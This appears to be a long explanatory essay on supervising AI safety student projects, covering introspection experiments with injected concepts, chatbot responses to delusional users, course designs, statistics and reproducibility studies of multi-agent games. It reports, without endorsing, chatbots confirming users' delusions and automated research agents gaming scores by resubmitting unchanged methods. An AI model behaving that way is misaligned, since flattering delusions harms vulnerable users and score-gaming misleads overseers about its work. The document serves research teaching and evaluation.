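They were not the first to find this. Victor Godet, who describes himself as new to the field, had already reported it in *Introspection or confusion?*, a forum post that a literature search limited to papers would have missed. He ran the yes-or-no test on small open models, including some from the Llama family, and measured the logit gap on a control question. He used the same question about 1+1=3 that they did. The gap shifted on the control question as it did on the detection question, and he attributed the whole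 effect to noise. According to a reader's comment, the post was online in November 2025, so it was probably there before the class report was due.

Godet also published the localization test first. His post *Introspection via localization* (28 December 2025) uses nearly the same prompt and sentences as the students' March version, but with five sentences instead of ten. The March version's reference list omits it. Other student teams could easily make the same omission, since much alignment work appears on forums first. A supervisor can prevent it by asking where each prompt came from.

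No workshop or conference appears to have accepted either version. The March version includes the impact statement that ICML asks for, so the team probably prepared it for that conference or one of its workshops. In November 2026, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues still cited it as a preprint in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, but they built their own experiments on a nine-sentence version of the localization test. Zou and colleagues cite the students' finding about yes-or-no questions as a reason for designing their task differently, and *Introspection or entropy?* credits the students with much of its experimental design.

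In a further paper from July, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), the three students repeated the control, tested six models and trained small ones to do better at localization. A Llama model with about one billion parameters improved from 9.6%, which is chance, to 60.6%. The students also report that the training carried over to the strength comparison, where the score rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Chance on that task is 50%, so the evidence that the skill carried over is weak.

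### What other groups found in 2026

Other researchers have since tested whether the students' negative result holds for other models. In *Introspection or entropy?*, the detection question moved only 0.013 logits further than the factual controls on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the difference varied widely between models. It was +4.14 in one small Qwen model, +3.27 in a three-billion-parameter Llama, and −2.79 in an OLMo model. A team that tests only one model, as most class projects do, could therefore get either answer depending on which model it picks.

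The post also reports tests on questions whose right answer is "yes", such as whether the Earth is round. Injection pushed several models towards "no" on these questions, which is consistent with a general loss of confidence but not with a pure bias towards "yes".

Much larger models behave differently. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest openly available Llama. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection 53.9% of the time and Llama 31.7%. Neither reported one in the runs without an injection (30 and 50 runs, respectively). The models showed little general tendency to shift towards "yes" on questions where the answer was plainly no.

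They then tried harder controls that more closely resembled the real question. When they asked whether another model had received an injection, Qwen answered yes at many layers as often as it did about itself. Even at one of the more favourable settings, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. At some layers, Qwen still reported an injection in itself more often than it made any of these false claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of the detection is real.

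These large models could not reliably name the concept. When Qwen named the wrong one, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had planted. This looks a lot like what the class report's title describes, a model that can detect that something is off but can't identify what.

Two other papers support the view that detection is real in some models. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers planted concepts in the stored record of an earlier part of the conversation. They turned the steering off before the model replied, so the vector could not directly put the word in the reply. When given a document explaining how this could work, the model identified injections in 39.9% of cases, with false alarms in 0.8%. Without the document, the injection had almost no effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar and colleagues including Lindsey, traces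 a chain of internal features that leads from an injection to a report of it. The base model, which had not yet gone through the later stages of training, lacked this chain.

A model that detects something unusual may still not be introspecting. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without changing its activations. Four open models often mistook these trials for injections, even when the researchers explained the difference. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models were probably responding to anything unusual. Zou and colleagues disagree that this counts against introspection, so the dispute is partly about what "introspection" means.

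The localization result has held up better, although the conditions of the test affect it a great deal. The students' prompt assumed that there was always an injection to find. Zou and colleagues also let the model answer "none", and they varied how they labelled the ten positions. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, the students' model:

| Labels for the ten positions | Right position, when they injected a concept | Right answer of "none", when they did not |
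|---|---|---|
| Digits in order | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| Letters in order | 45.8% | 96.7% |
| Number words in order | 55.5% | 93.3% |
| Digits, shuffled | 35.7% | 13.3% |
| Letters, shuffled | 30.1% | 76.7% |
| Number words, shuffled | 27.2% | 26.7% |

Every figure for the right position is well above the 10% expected from guessing. But with shuffled digits, the model reported an injection on about 87% of the trials that had none. These results agree with the students' March findings that this model has real information about where an injection happened, but its claims that one happened are unreliable.

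Rubin and colleagues ask how impressive localization is. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to find the altered sentence from the activations of OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of base training, the model's accuracy had reached 89.6%. Even before training, when the model's weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against about 11% for guessing. The location of an injection therefore seems easy to learn to read from the activations, and a model that reports it may have no broader knowledge of its own workings.

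### Which control to ask for

A supervisor with 30 minutes per group could have caught the problem in December by asking what a model that detects nothing would score on the test. For a yes-or-no question, nobody knows the score until someone tries the same injection with a different question. Students can usually work out the control themselves from there.

Localization needs its own control, because the injection might make one sentence stand out. Godet tried the same procedure with the question "Which sentence do you prefer?" and got chance accuracy, so the injection does not make the model pick the altered sentence regardless of the question. But a commenter on *Introspection via localization* asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model which sentence was more abstract, and it picked the altered one at least as often as when asked about injected thoughts. The model may be detecting a change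 in the sentence's apparent meaning without representing it as tampering.

The students could have afforded the control in December, but they needed someone to suggest it early enough for them to rewrite the paper around the answer. The six kinds of prompt and 480 settings come to 2,880 replies of at most 100 words or so, about 96,000 tokens in all. At a modest 50 tokens a second, one rented graphics processor could write them in about half an hour. Asking three factual questions at each setting would have added 1,440 one-word answers and a few minutes of computing.

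A one-page project proposal could ask each group to name the most boring explanation for the result it hopes to get, and the run that would test for it. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, Rinberg recommends that staff share their grading rubrics early. If the rubric gives as much credit for finding that an effect disappears under a control as for finding the effect, students have less reason to leave the control until the last week.

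## Fitting a question into a term: UC San Diego, Stanford and Princeton

Asking for a control helps only if the team still has time to run it. That depends on how early a course makes students commit to a question and on scoping, or narrowing the question to what the team can answer in time. UC San Diego, Stanford and Princeton have each published enough of their course plans to show how they handle both.

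### Three course designs

UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) ran for a ten-week quarter under Yu-Xiang Wang and two teaching assistants. Students had the first two weeks to form teams and look for ideas. They handed in a two-page proposal in week five, gave a five-minute update in week eight, and presented at a small symposium in exam week, with fifteen minutes per team and five for questions. Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave the class access to its fine-tuning service, Tinker, so teams could train a model without renting hardware.

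Students had to fit the project around the course's other work. The project counted for 25% of the grade, as did a closed-book quiz four days before the symposium. Weekly homework counted for 40%, but Wang set none over Thanksgiving so that teams could work on their projects.

Stanford (2025) gives the project more weight in its course CS 120, a third of the grade, but expects less of it. Students can write a literature review or a policy recommendation instead of running experiments. The staff point students to recent conference and workshop papers for ideas but say they don't expect work of that standard. Each student also reviews two classmates' projects, and the quality of those reviews makes up a twelfth of the grade, down from a tenth in the Stanford (2024) edition. At Harvard, Rinberg considered making students comment on one or two other projects, but thought the course would have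 to start its projects earlier for that to work.

Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025), taught by Peter Henderson, requires the most work on the proposal. Teams of two or three write three to four pages in the form of a short grant application. They explain why the problem matters and what earlier researchers have done, state their hypothesis, and list the data, models and metrics they will use. They also summarize any pilot work and describe what remains, including the obstacles they foresee and the points where they will have to choose a direction.

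| | UC San Diego, fall 2025 | Stanford, fall 2025 | Princeton, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project's share of the grade | 25% | a third, plus a twelfth for peer reviews | 50% |
| Choosing the question | two-page proposal, 30 October (week 5) | the sixth weekly quiz helps students find a topic | three- to four-page proposal, 7 March (week 6) |
| Later checks | five-minute update, 20 November | optional feedback sessions, 2 and 4 December | talk, 23 April |
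| Final report | 8 December | 5 December | 6 May |
| Time from choice to report | 39 days | about five weeks | 60 days, including a week's recess |

In all three courses, students settle on a question about halfway through the term. That leaves five to nine weeks for research, which is more than Harvard's one month but well short of a term. An earlier deadline need not lock students in. Another Stanford course, described on its *Course Project* page, collects proposals on 10 April, early in the spring quarter, but the proposal is worth only 4% of the grade and students can change their minds afterwards. A general research course at Stanford grades eight short progress reports at 2.5% each, so a team can't easily lose three weeks unnoticed.

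### What makes a question answerable

A question that fits into ten weeks usually contains one claim, such as "Regular reality checks make a chatbot less likely to agree with a delusion." Adding "and they work better on newer models" introduces a second claim. The team then has to compare the sizes of two effects, which takes far more data than detecting either one.

The team should be able to start with an existing model and dataset. Students who build their own dataset often spend most of the term on it and have only a week left to use it. Before seeing results, the team should also settle on the scale, the person or model that grades, and the comparison that will answer the question. A team that records six measures and picks one afterward will probably find one that changed.

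By about week three, the team needs a pilot, a tiny version of the whole experiment from first input to graded score, mainly to check that the code works and to see how much the scores vary. Neither UC San Diego nor Princeton schedules a pilot before the proposal, though Princeton asks students to describe any they have run. If the pilot came first, students would know whether there was an effect to study before they committed to studying it.

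The pilot may show no effect, so the team should choose a fallback beforehand, ideally one that uses the same code. It also helps to ask in week one what the team would write if the answer were no. Reproducing a published result works well because other researchers want to know whether or not it holds up. If a new method fails, the team is left with a negative result, which is hard to establish in one term.

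### Chatbots and delusions

One of the Harvard projects had most of these properties. It began with Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), a forum post on how chatbots respond to users who are losing touch with reality. Hua had Grok-4 play a user whose mental state gets worse over twelve messages, then grade the replies of the chatbot being tested. He tested eleven chatbots with nine fictional users. The work took him ten days and cost about $100 in fees.

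In *AI-induced psychosis*, Chung, Liu and colleagues reproduced the test on GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. They added nine control personas who were as intense and ambitious as the delusional ones but had realistic goals, such as founding a startup. Replies to the delusional personas drifted further from the chatbot's first answer than replies to the controls did. None of the models entirely avoided confirming delusions.

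The students then tried three interventions on GPT-4o. Grounding inserted periodic reality checks into the conversation. A persona prompt at the start instructed the model to follow guidelines like a therapist's. The combined version used both and added summaries of the user's beliefs. GPT-4o also graded the replies in this part of the project, so it was evaluating its own output.

| Condition | Average rating for confirming delusions | Reduction |
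|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.95 | |
| Grounding | 1.04 | 47% |
| Combined | 1.19 | 39% |
| Persona prompt | 1.38 | 29% |

The 47% reduction depends on where the rating scale starts, and the poster's scale of 1 to 5 can't be right. With a minimum of 1 and an average of 1.04, nearly all the ratings would have to be 1, and their standard deviation (a measure of spread) could be at most 0.4. The students report 1.13, so the scale must have started lower. In a later paper they used a scale from −1 to 4. Going from 1.95 to 1.04 is a 47% reduction on a scale that starts at 0, but a 31% reduction on one that starts at −1, because the averages are then 2.95 and 2.04 points above the bottom. The drop of 0.91 points is the same on either scale and would have been the better number to report.

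Their statistics also treat each rating as independent. The test they report implies about 408 ratings, or 102 per condition, close to the 108 possible with nine personas and twelve replies each. But replies in the same conversation resemble each other, since a chatbot that has accepted a delusion in its fifth reply will probably accept it in the sixth. A standard correction divides the number of ratings by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of ratings per conversation and r is how strongly they resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If r were 0.5, the 108 possible ratings in a condition would count as about 17 independent ones.

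### The same project over ten weeks

The students had about a month. With ten weeks, a team could study the same question as follows. The estimates assume that each conversation costs about $1 and takes about 13 minutes, roughly as Hua's did.

- Week 1: The team writes down its claim, that periodic reality checks lower how strongly GPT-4o confirms a delusion over twelve turns. It downloads the prompts and personas that Hua published.
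- Week 2: It runs GPT-4o on the nine personas without any intervention and reads every transcript. Two members grade a sample of replies by hand before they look at the grading model's scores. If they often disagree with it, they rewrite the grading instructions now.
- Week 3: The pilot runs all nine personas with and without reality checks. These 18 conversations cost about $18 and take four hours, even one after another.
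- Week 4: The team writes its proposal, using the pilot to estimate how many personas it needs. It fixes the scale, chooses a grader other than GPT-4o, and decides to give each conversation one score.
- Week 5: A language model drafts 21 more personas, as one did for Hua, and the students edit them. They now have 30.
- Week 6: The main experiment runs each persona three times: with no intervention, with reality checks, and with neutral interruptions of the same length at the same points. This makes 90 conversations.
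- Week 7: The team runs the baseline, a single instruction at the start of the conversation. It also tries the reality checks on 30 ordinary ambitious users, because a chatbot that doubts everybody's startup is not much of an improvement.
- Week 8: A second model grades everything again, and the students read the conversations on which the two graders differ.
- Week 9: The experiments stop. The team runs the analysis it chose in week four and starts writing.
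- Week 10: It finishes the report and the poster.

The conversations would cost under $200. The neutral interruption in week six is the control condition that the December poster lacks. Any pause might break a conversation's momentum, so without this control nobody can tell whether the reality checks help because of their content.

The team decides at the end of week three whether to change course. If GPT-4o hardly ever confirms a delusion in the pilot, reality checks have little to improve. The team would then switch to comparing four models on the nine personas, which needs 36 conversations and no new code. Hua also suggests rewriting the personas as drug users to see how the results change, a small extension that would suit a team in this position.

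### What the students cut

The same four students continued after the course, and their work reached ICML in 2026, so at least three of Harvard's nineteen projects continued. In *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues dropped the four-model comparison and the drift analysis from their main claim and focused on whether grounding works better than no intervention. ICML lists the same abstract under a second title, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, probably because two workshops accepted it.

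The students used only 27 conversations, one for each combination of the nine personas and three conditions. Two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, graded whole conversations instead of single replies. Before grading, the students removed the intervention prompts from the transcripts to hide the condition from the graders. This worked only partly, since a simple classifier still guessed the condition correctly from the chatbot's wording 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance.

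Grounding scored 0.55 points lower than no intervention, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.73. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, the students took the difference between the two scores for each persona. If grounding did nothing, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, which gives 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns of signs. Four of them are as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 4/512, or 0.0078.

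In December the students had concluded that grounding worked best. In the new version it was indistinguishable from the one-time persona prompt, with a difference of 0.03 points. A stricter measure tends to bring this kind of change. The narrower paper makes a smaller claim from fewer conversations and is much easier to believe, though the students note that it still relies on nine invented users and automated judges and has no evidence about patients.

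### How many trials a comparison needs

Many class projects compare two rates, such as how often a model gives in to a user with and without some safeguard. Suppose a chatbot confirms a delusion in 60% of conversations, and a team wants to find out if a new prompt lowers this to 50%. The usual estimate of the number of conversations per condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)²

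n = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so roughly 390 conversations per condition is a safe figure, or 780 in all.

The 1.96 reflects the convention of accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist. When there is no real difference, chance produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors about 5% of the time. A standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference. On a bell curve, 80% of the area lies below a point 0.84 standard errors above the centre, so adding 0.84 gives a power of 80%.

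The terms 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.5 measure how much yes-or-no results vary by chance, which is greatest at a rate of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. The denominator is the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 trials per condition, compared with 90 for telling 50% from 70% and 36 for telling 50% from 80%.

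At Hua's prices, 780 conversations would cost about $780, more than the $500 Harvard offered each group. A team with ten weeks should therefore look for large effects or use a more sensitive design. Running the same persona in both conditions helps because it keeps differences between personas out of the comparison. Scores on a scale also give more information than a yes or no. The 390 trials must be independent, and a team that collected 43 ratings from each of nine personas would have far fewer than 390 independent trials.

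### The same question, too broad

A natural question for this project would be "Do chatbots cause psychosis, and how can companies prevent it?" It matters more than the question the students answered, but no team could answer it in a term because the study would need real users, a clinical definition of psychosis, a comparison group that does not use chatbots, months of follow-up and approval from an ethics board.

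Professional researchers have managed only parts of it. According to Futurism's *Crunching Numbers*, a team with members at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Chicago examined the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of 82 messages per conversation, compared with 24 in a twelve-turn simulation. Because the study recruited only people who reported harm, it can describe how these conversations go but can't show how often chatbots cause harm.

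The word "chatbots" is too broad as well. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, some held in the ordinary chat interface and some through the API, the connection that programmers use. Results from the chat interface differed widely from results through the API. Hua reached his models through APIs, and the students adapted his method, so neither study shows how the ChatGPT app behaves. Hua also found that Claude 4 Sonnet did well with his personas but badly on a similar test with different ones. A title that named GPT-4o, the API and the set of personas would be duller, but it would describe what a team can measure in ten weeks.

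### What is worth ten weeks now that AI agents run experiments

Hua wrote that he would not have attempted his project without help from language models. Since then, AI agents have taken over much more of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten known faults, such as sycophancy and deception, in small open models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, got a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents shared their results on a forum.

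Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues put the cost of each agent at $4 an hour, so five agents cost about $130 for 6.4 hours, not counting the graphics processors, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

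This overstates the agents' lead somewhat, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. But Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

The implications are fairly bleak for a common type of course project, which applies a known training method to a small model and reports that a benchmark improved. Three students might try four or five variations in a term, while the agents try 150 in two days. Such a project can still teach students how training works, but it's hard to see why another researcher would read the paper, and workshop reviewers already get plenty of AI-written submissions.

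Agents need a benchmark to optimize against, though. Chen and colleagues picked faults that already had public benchmarks, and when the agents optimized against only one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. They propose that humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and humans refine what the agents find. New kinds of failure have no benchmark at first. Chatbots that feed delusions had none in 2025, and the hard part of both Hua's work and the students' was deciding what should count as confirming a delusion.

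Somebody also has to check the results. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. Students do the same when they rerun an experiment until it works, and a student who has done a sample-size calculation will know why this is a problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that much alignment research involves judgements that are difficult to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice.

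There is some evidence that AI models are still poor at choosing questions. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate research proposals by Claude Opus 4.6, and built a test from 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers also rated AI proposals below human papers on average, but the two groups overlapped. They gave one real paper from 2026 an overall score of 25 and one AI proposal a 50, and guessed that an AI had written both.

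This is a reasonable case for teaching students to choose and check questions, but low agreement among experts weakens it. The researchers in the TASTE study had between six months and four years of experience, and before they discussed the proposals, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion raised this to 68%, but only for judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by also dropping pairs with similar scores. If experts agree so little, a course may not be able to teach good judgement about proposals, or at least nobody could tell if it had. However, a reader of the *TASTE* post worked out that the raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which is too little for a considered opinion.

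Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different prompts.

The low agreement is a good argument for pilots. If experienced researchers can't reliably tell from a page of text which proposal is better, a teaching fellow with 30 minutes can't either, and a small version of the experiment is a better guide than anyone's opinion. Pilots used to take students a long time because they had to write all the code themselves. With agents writing the code, a team could pilot three questions in the first three weeks and explain in its proposal why it dropped two of them.

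Princeton students practise the checking by debating a published paper each week as if they were its reviewers, with some attacking it and others defending it. The critics have to name the experiment that is missing, not just call the existing ones unconvincing. The rest of the class scores the paper before and after the debate to see whether the argument changed anyone's mind.

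## Amsterdam's reproducibility course: submission as part of the assignment

Master's students in AI at the University of Amsterdam rerun published experiments, whereas Princeton's students debate whether a result would survive another experiment. The Amsterdam students' compulsory course, Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality and Transparency in AI (FACT-AI), takes up four weeks full time. Groups of four take a paper from a leading conference, rerun its main experiments and write a reproducibility report on which of the original claims held up. According to a 2022 University of Amsterdam article, this report decides the grade. Staff also encourage the groups to submit it for outside review.

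Much of FACT-AI concerns systems that do what their builders asked but still treat people badly, such as a hiring algorithm that mostly picks men, so it is not a course on alignment. The two subjects do overlap on transparency, and recent Amsterdam reports have tested how language models cooperate and negotiate with one another, which alignment researchers also study.

### From a shared repository to a journal

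Submission became part of the course over its early years. In the first year, 2020, the groups' code went into a shared open-source repository. In the second, the staff encouraged students to enter the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an annual call for reruns of published work, and ReScience, a journal for reproductions in computational science, accepted nine of their reports. In the third, 21 of the 43 papers accepted by the challenge came from Amsterdam, including the best paper and two runners-up. The university did not say how many groups had entered, so these figures don't give an acceptance rate.

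In 2022 each teaching assistant supervised three or four groups, according to *TA*, one assistant's web page about the job, so the 21 successful groups alone would have needed at least six assistants. The assistants used an algorithm to match papers to students' preferences, helped the groups submit, and graded them. Paul Hilders, who shared the best paper award, credited strong classmates and an experienced supervisor who was always available and read the drafts critically.

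The students also have far more time than Harvard's did. Four people working full time for four weeks have about 640 hours, though lectures and reading take some of that. A Harvard team of three probably spent 30 to 45 hours on its final project.

Joelle Pineau started the challenge in 2018, and NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes its later changes. In 2023 the organisers moved the reports from ReScience to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with open peer review. They held the first in-person conference at Princeton in 2025, and the challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. Authors must first get their report into TMLR, and the committee then checks little more than whether it fits the track. Authors present their reports at the conference in Sydney, but NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* specifies that the reports belong to TMLR and not to the NeurIPS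 proceedings. An Amsterdam group that takes this route gets a journal article, which is harder to get than a workshop paper.

MLRC's deadlines suit a January course reasonably well. MLRC's *[CFP] ML Reproducibility Challenge 2025* set deadlines of 21 February for authors to declare their intent and 20 June for them to have TMLR's decision. For 2026 the final date was 30 September, eight months after the course.

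There seems to be no public count of Amsterdam's reports for 2024 to 2026. ML Anthology's *TMLR 2025* lists 1,432 papers, including several reproductions, but does not give the authors' universities. The journal's weekly announcements also leave them out. In May 2026, for example, TMLR (2026) gave its reproducibility certification to a report on a fairness method. The report's four authors may or may not have taken the course.

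Two recent reports on language models come from Amsterdam students. They very probably began in the course, since both have four authors and one group keeps its code in a repository called FACT29.

### Agents that share a lake

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents fish the same lake. Each month the agents decide privately how much to catch, then talk. If fewer than 5 tons of fish remain, the lake collapses. Otherwise the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. The agents can safely take 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 each, because the other 50 grow back to 100. They succeed if the lake lasts twelve months.

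The students tested two claims, and both held. The first was that only the largest models manage to cooperate. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o kept fish in the lake for the full year, while the six smaller or older models lasted one or two months. With GPT-4o-mini, which the students added, each agent took 20 tons and the lake was empty after a month.

The second claim was that agents cooperate better when the prompt tells them what will happen if everyone takes more than a certain amount. With that sentence added, GPT-3.5 went from one month to twelve and Llama-3-8B from two to twelve. But the sentence also gives the model the safe amount, so it may help with arithmetic more than with ethics. A run with only the number in the prompt would distinguish the two effects.

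One of the students' extensions limits the first claim. They rewrote the story so that the agents share a house that is filling with rubbish, but kept the mathematics the same. Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini all lasted twelve months in the house, though none had lasted more than two at the lake. Small models can evidently cooperate when the problem looks like household chores, so "only the largest models" is true of the fishing version but may not be true of many others.

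In another extension, the students tested whether Japanese instructions would make the agents more cooperative and found no significant difference. However, two of the three models they tried had already lasted the full twelve months in English, so only GPT-4o-mini could have improved. One model is weak evidence that language makes no difference.

The original setup files did not work, so the students contacted the GovSim researchers, who fixed them. The experiments took about 70 hours on the Dutch national supercomputer, which limited the students to three runs per setting when they tested the original claims. They paid the fees for commercial models themselves, whereas Harvard reimbursed its groups.

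### Agents that negotiate

The second report, *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026), tested a benchmark that Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2024. Six agents negotiate over five issues in a building project, such as how tall a tower should be. Each has a private score for every option and a minimum it must reach. A deal is acceptable if at least five agents reach their minimum, including the two who hold a veto. Of the base game's 720 possible deals, 55 are acceptable. The students ran each model through 20 games.

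The students identified three claims. They concluded that the evidence did not support the first, that users can objectively compare models' negotiating skills with the benchmark. The second was that the benchmark's games are diverse and easy to adjust, and the students found them adjustable but not diverse. They concluded that the third claim held: models told to be greedy or hostile behave that way and harm the group.

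The table below shows the percentage of games that ended in an acceptable deal. The original baseline and the GPT-4 figures come from Abdelnabi and colleagues, and the rest from the students.

| Game | Original baseline | Students' baseline | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 37 | 63 | 81 | 55 | 80 | 85 |
| Game 1 | 46 | 79 | 65 | 35 | 25 | 80 |
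| Game 2 | 62 | 68 | 70 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Game 3 | 79 | 83 | 86 | 55 | 0 | 80 |

They dispute the first claim because the hardest game depends on the model. Mistral-Small reached a deal in 80% of base games but never in Game 3. That is a good reason not to rank models on one game. But Qwen beat GPT-4o mini on every game in the table, so the benchmark can separate some pairs of models, and calling the claim "unsupported" seems a little strong.

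The baseline is a more serious problem. In the original version, each agent follows a rule instead of using a language model. It starts from the last deal and improves the issues it cares about most until the deal meets its minimum. The students could not match the published numbers because the code was not available and the paper did not define which issues come first. They had the agents take the issues in random order instead and called the results comparable.

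The random-order rule did better than both the original baseline and GPT-4o mini on all four games. It also beat GPT-4 on all four by a stricter measure, how often a deal satisfies all six agents. On the base game the rule reached such a deal 47% of the time and GPT-4 33%, and on Game 1 the figures were 70% and 10%. The students say that a simple rule can solve the game and that the real difficulty is capturing human subtleties such as bluffing. A reader choosing a benchmark would probably want to see that in the abstract.

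For the second claim, the students asked GPT-4 for ten new games, using the prompt that Abdelnabi and colleagues supply. All ten were about construction projects, like the five originals. When the students removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, they got other settings, including a military budget and conference planning.

The students judged the third claim too generously. A greedy agent did keep more points for itself, and an agent that others targeted did lose points. But the claim also includes harm to the group, and GPT-4o mini's agents reached more deals in four of the six greedy or hostile variants. With two greedy agents, the rate rose from 55% to 95%, an increase that chance would rarely produce in 20 games. The students discuss one of these increases as a surprise, but they still count the claim as verified instead of reporting a partial failure to reproduce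 it.

### A false claim or a student's bug

A rerun can fail because the original claim is wrong, because the students made a mistake, or, as in the negotiation project, because the original code has a bug. Abdelnabi and colleagues had reported that agents sometimes leaked their private scores. The students found that when a model left out the markers around its public answer, the program showed its private notes to everyone, which accounted for most of the leaks in their runs. They changed the program to tolerate small formatting errors and then counted a leak only when private notes still appeared in a public answer. GPT-4o never leaked by that measure, but Llama-3-8B still had a leak rate of 69%, so the bug does not explain all the leaks.

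*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), another team's rerun of the same benchmark, set out to check, among other things, whether models with 8 billion parameters or fewer are unsuitable because they can't follow the game's format. With the more tolerant program reading its answers, Qwen2.5-7B reached a deal in 65% of games, ahead of GPT-4o mini, so its problem had been at least partly with the stricter program.

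Like Harvard's mid-term groups, Curvo and colleagues had a published result to match first. The eight original models they reran all passed or failed as before, so the rubbish result is unlikely to be a coding mistake. The negotiation group had a weaker check, because only two models appear in both studies, and the students got lower scores for both. Mixtral 8x7B scored 30% rather than 65%, and Llama-2-13B scored 30% rather than 57%.

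However, they had both compressed the models to fit their hardware and corrected a scoring script that had counted an earlier deal whenever the last one was invalid. Either change could have lowered the scores. They could have measured the effect of the correction without running a model again by also scoring their saved conversations with the old script.

Luck is another possible explanation. Summer school slides from ICAI (2025), a Dutch AI research network, show that identical settings can appear to give different results when only the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) changes. Twenty games per model are enough to tell a 50% success rate from one of about 88%, but not from 60% or 70%. The students' test of which parts of the prompt matter has the same problem. They ran all sixteen combinations of four parts, and GPT-4o mini scored anywhere from 5% to 65%.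 It did best with all four parts removed, but won only one more game than with all four kept.

Some failed reproductions can't be diagnosed without the original researchers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) had to rebuild three missing pieces of the study it was reproducing, including a search procedure that the original paper described only in seven lines of pseudocode. The team emailed the original researchers in July and August 2026 and got no reply. If a reproduction like that fails, nobody can tell whether the original claim or the reconstruction is at fault, so an honest report lists what the team rebuilt without assigning a cause.

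Having a second team reproduce the same paper also helps. TMLR (2025) certified another reproduction of the GovSim paper, by five different authors. A course could arrange this by giving the same paper to two groups that do not share code.

Independent teams often disagree, though. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 2026 event in which 1,221 participants used AI coding agents to check 2,226 papers in 19 days. Different teams reached conflicting results in 242 cases, about one in nine. A single failed rerun by four students should therefore lower confidence in a claim, but it does not settle whether the claim is true.

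### Grading a rerun that fails

Amsterdam's assistants graded students on their "reproduction effort", so a group could do well even if it reproduced none of the original numbers. Rinberg's method at Harvard, in which the grader compares the new chart with the published one, works only if the published chart is right. Students who know they will lose marks for a mismatch also have a reason to keep adjusting their code until the charts match.

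To reward a well-run reproduction that fails, a grader has to look at the process. ECIR's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* is a decent starting point for a rubric. The organizers of ECIR, an information retrieval conference, ask authors to explain why they chose the paper, how they tried to reproduce it, what they had to ask the original researchers and what went wrong. The reproduction does not need to succeed. An instructor could also ask groups to list every departure from the original setup and to name the result they matched first to show that their code worked.

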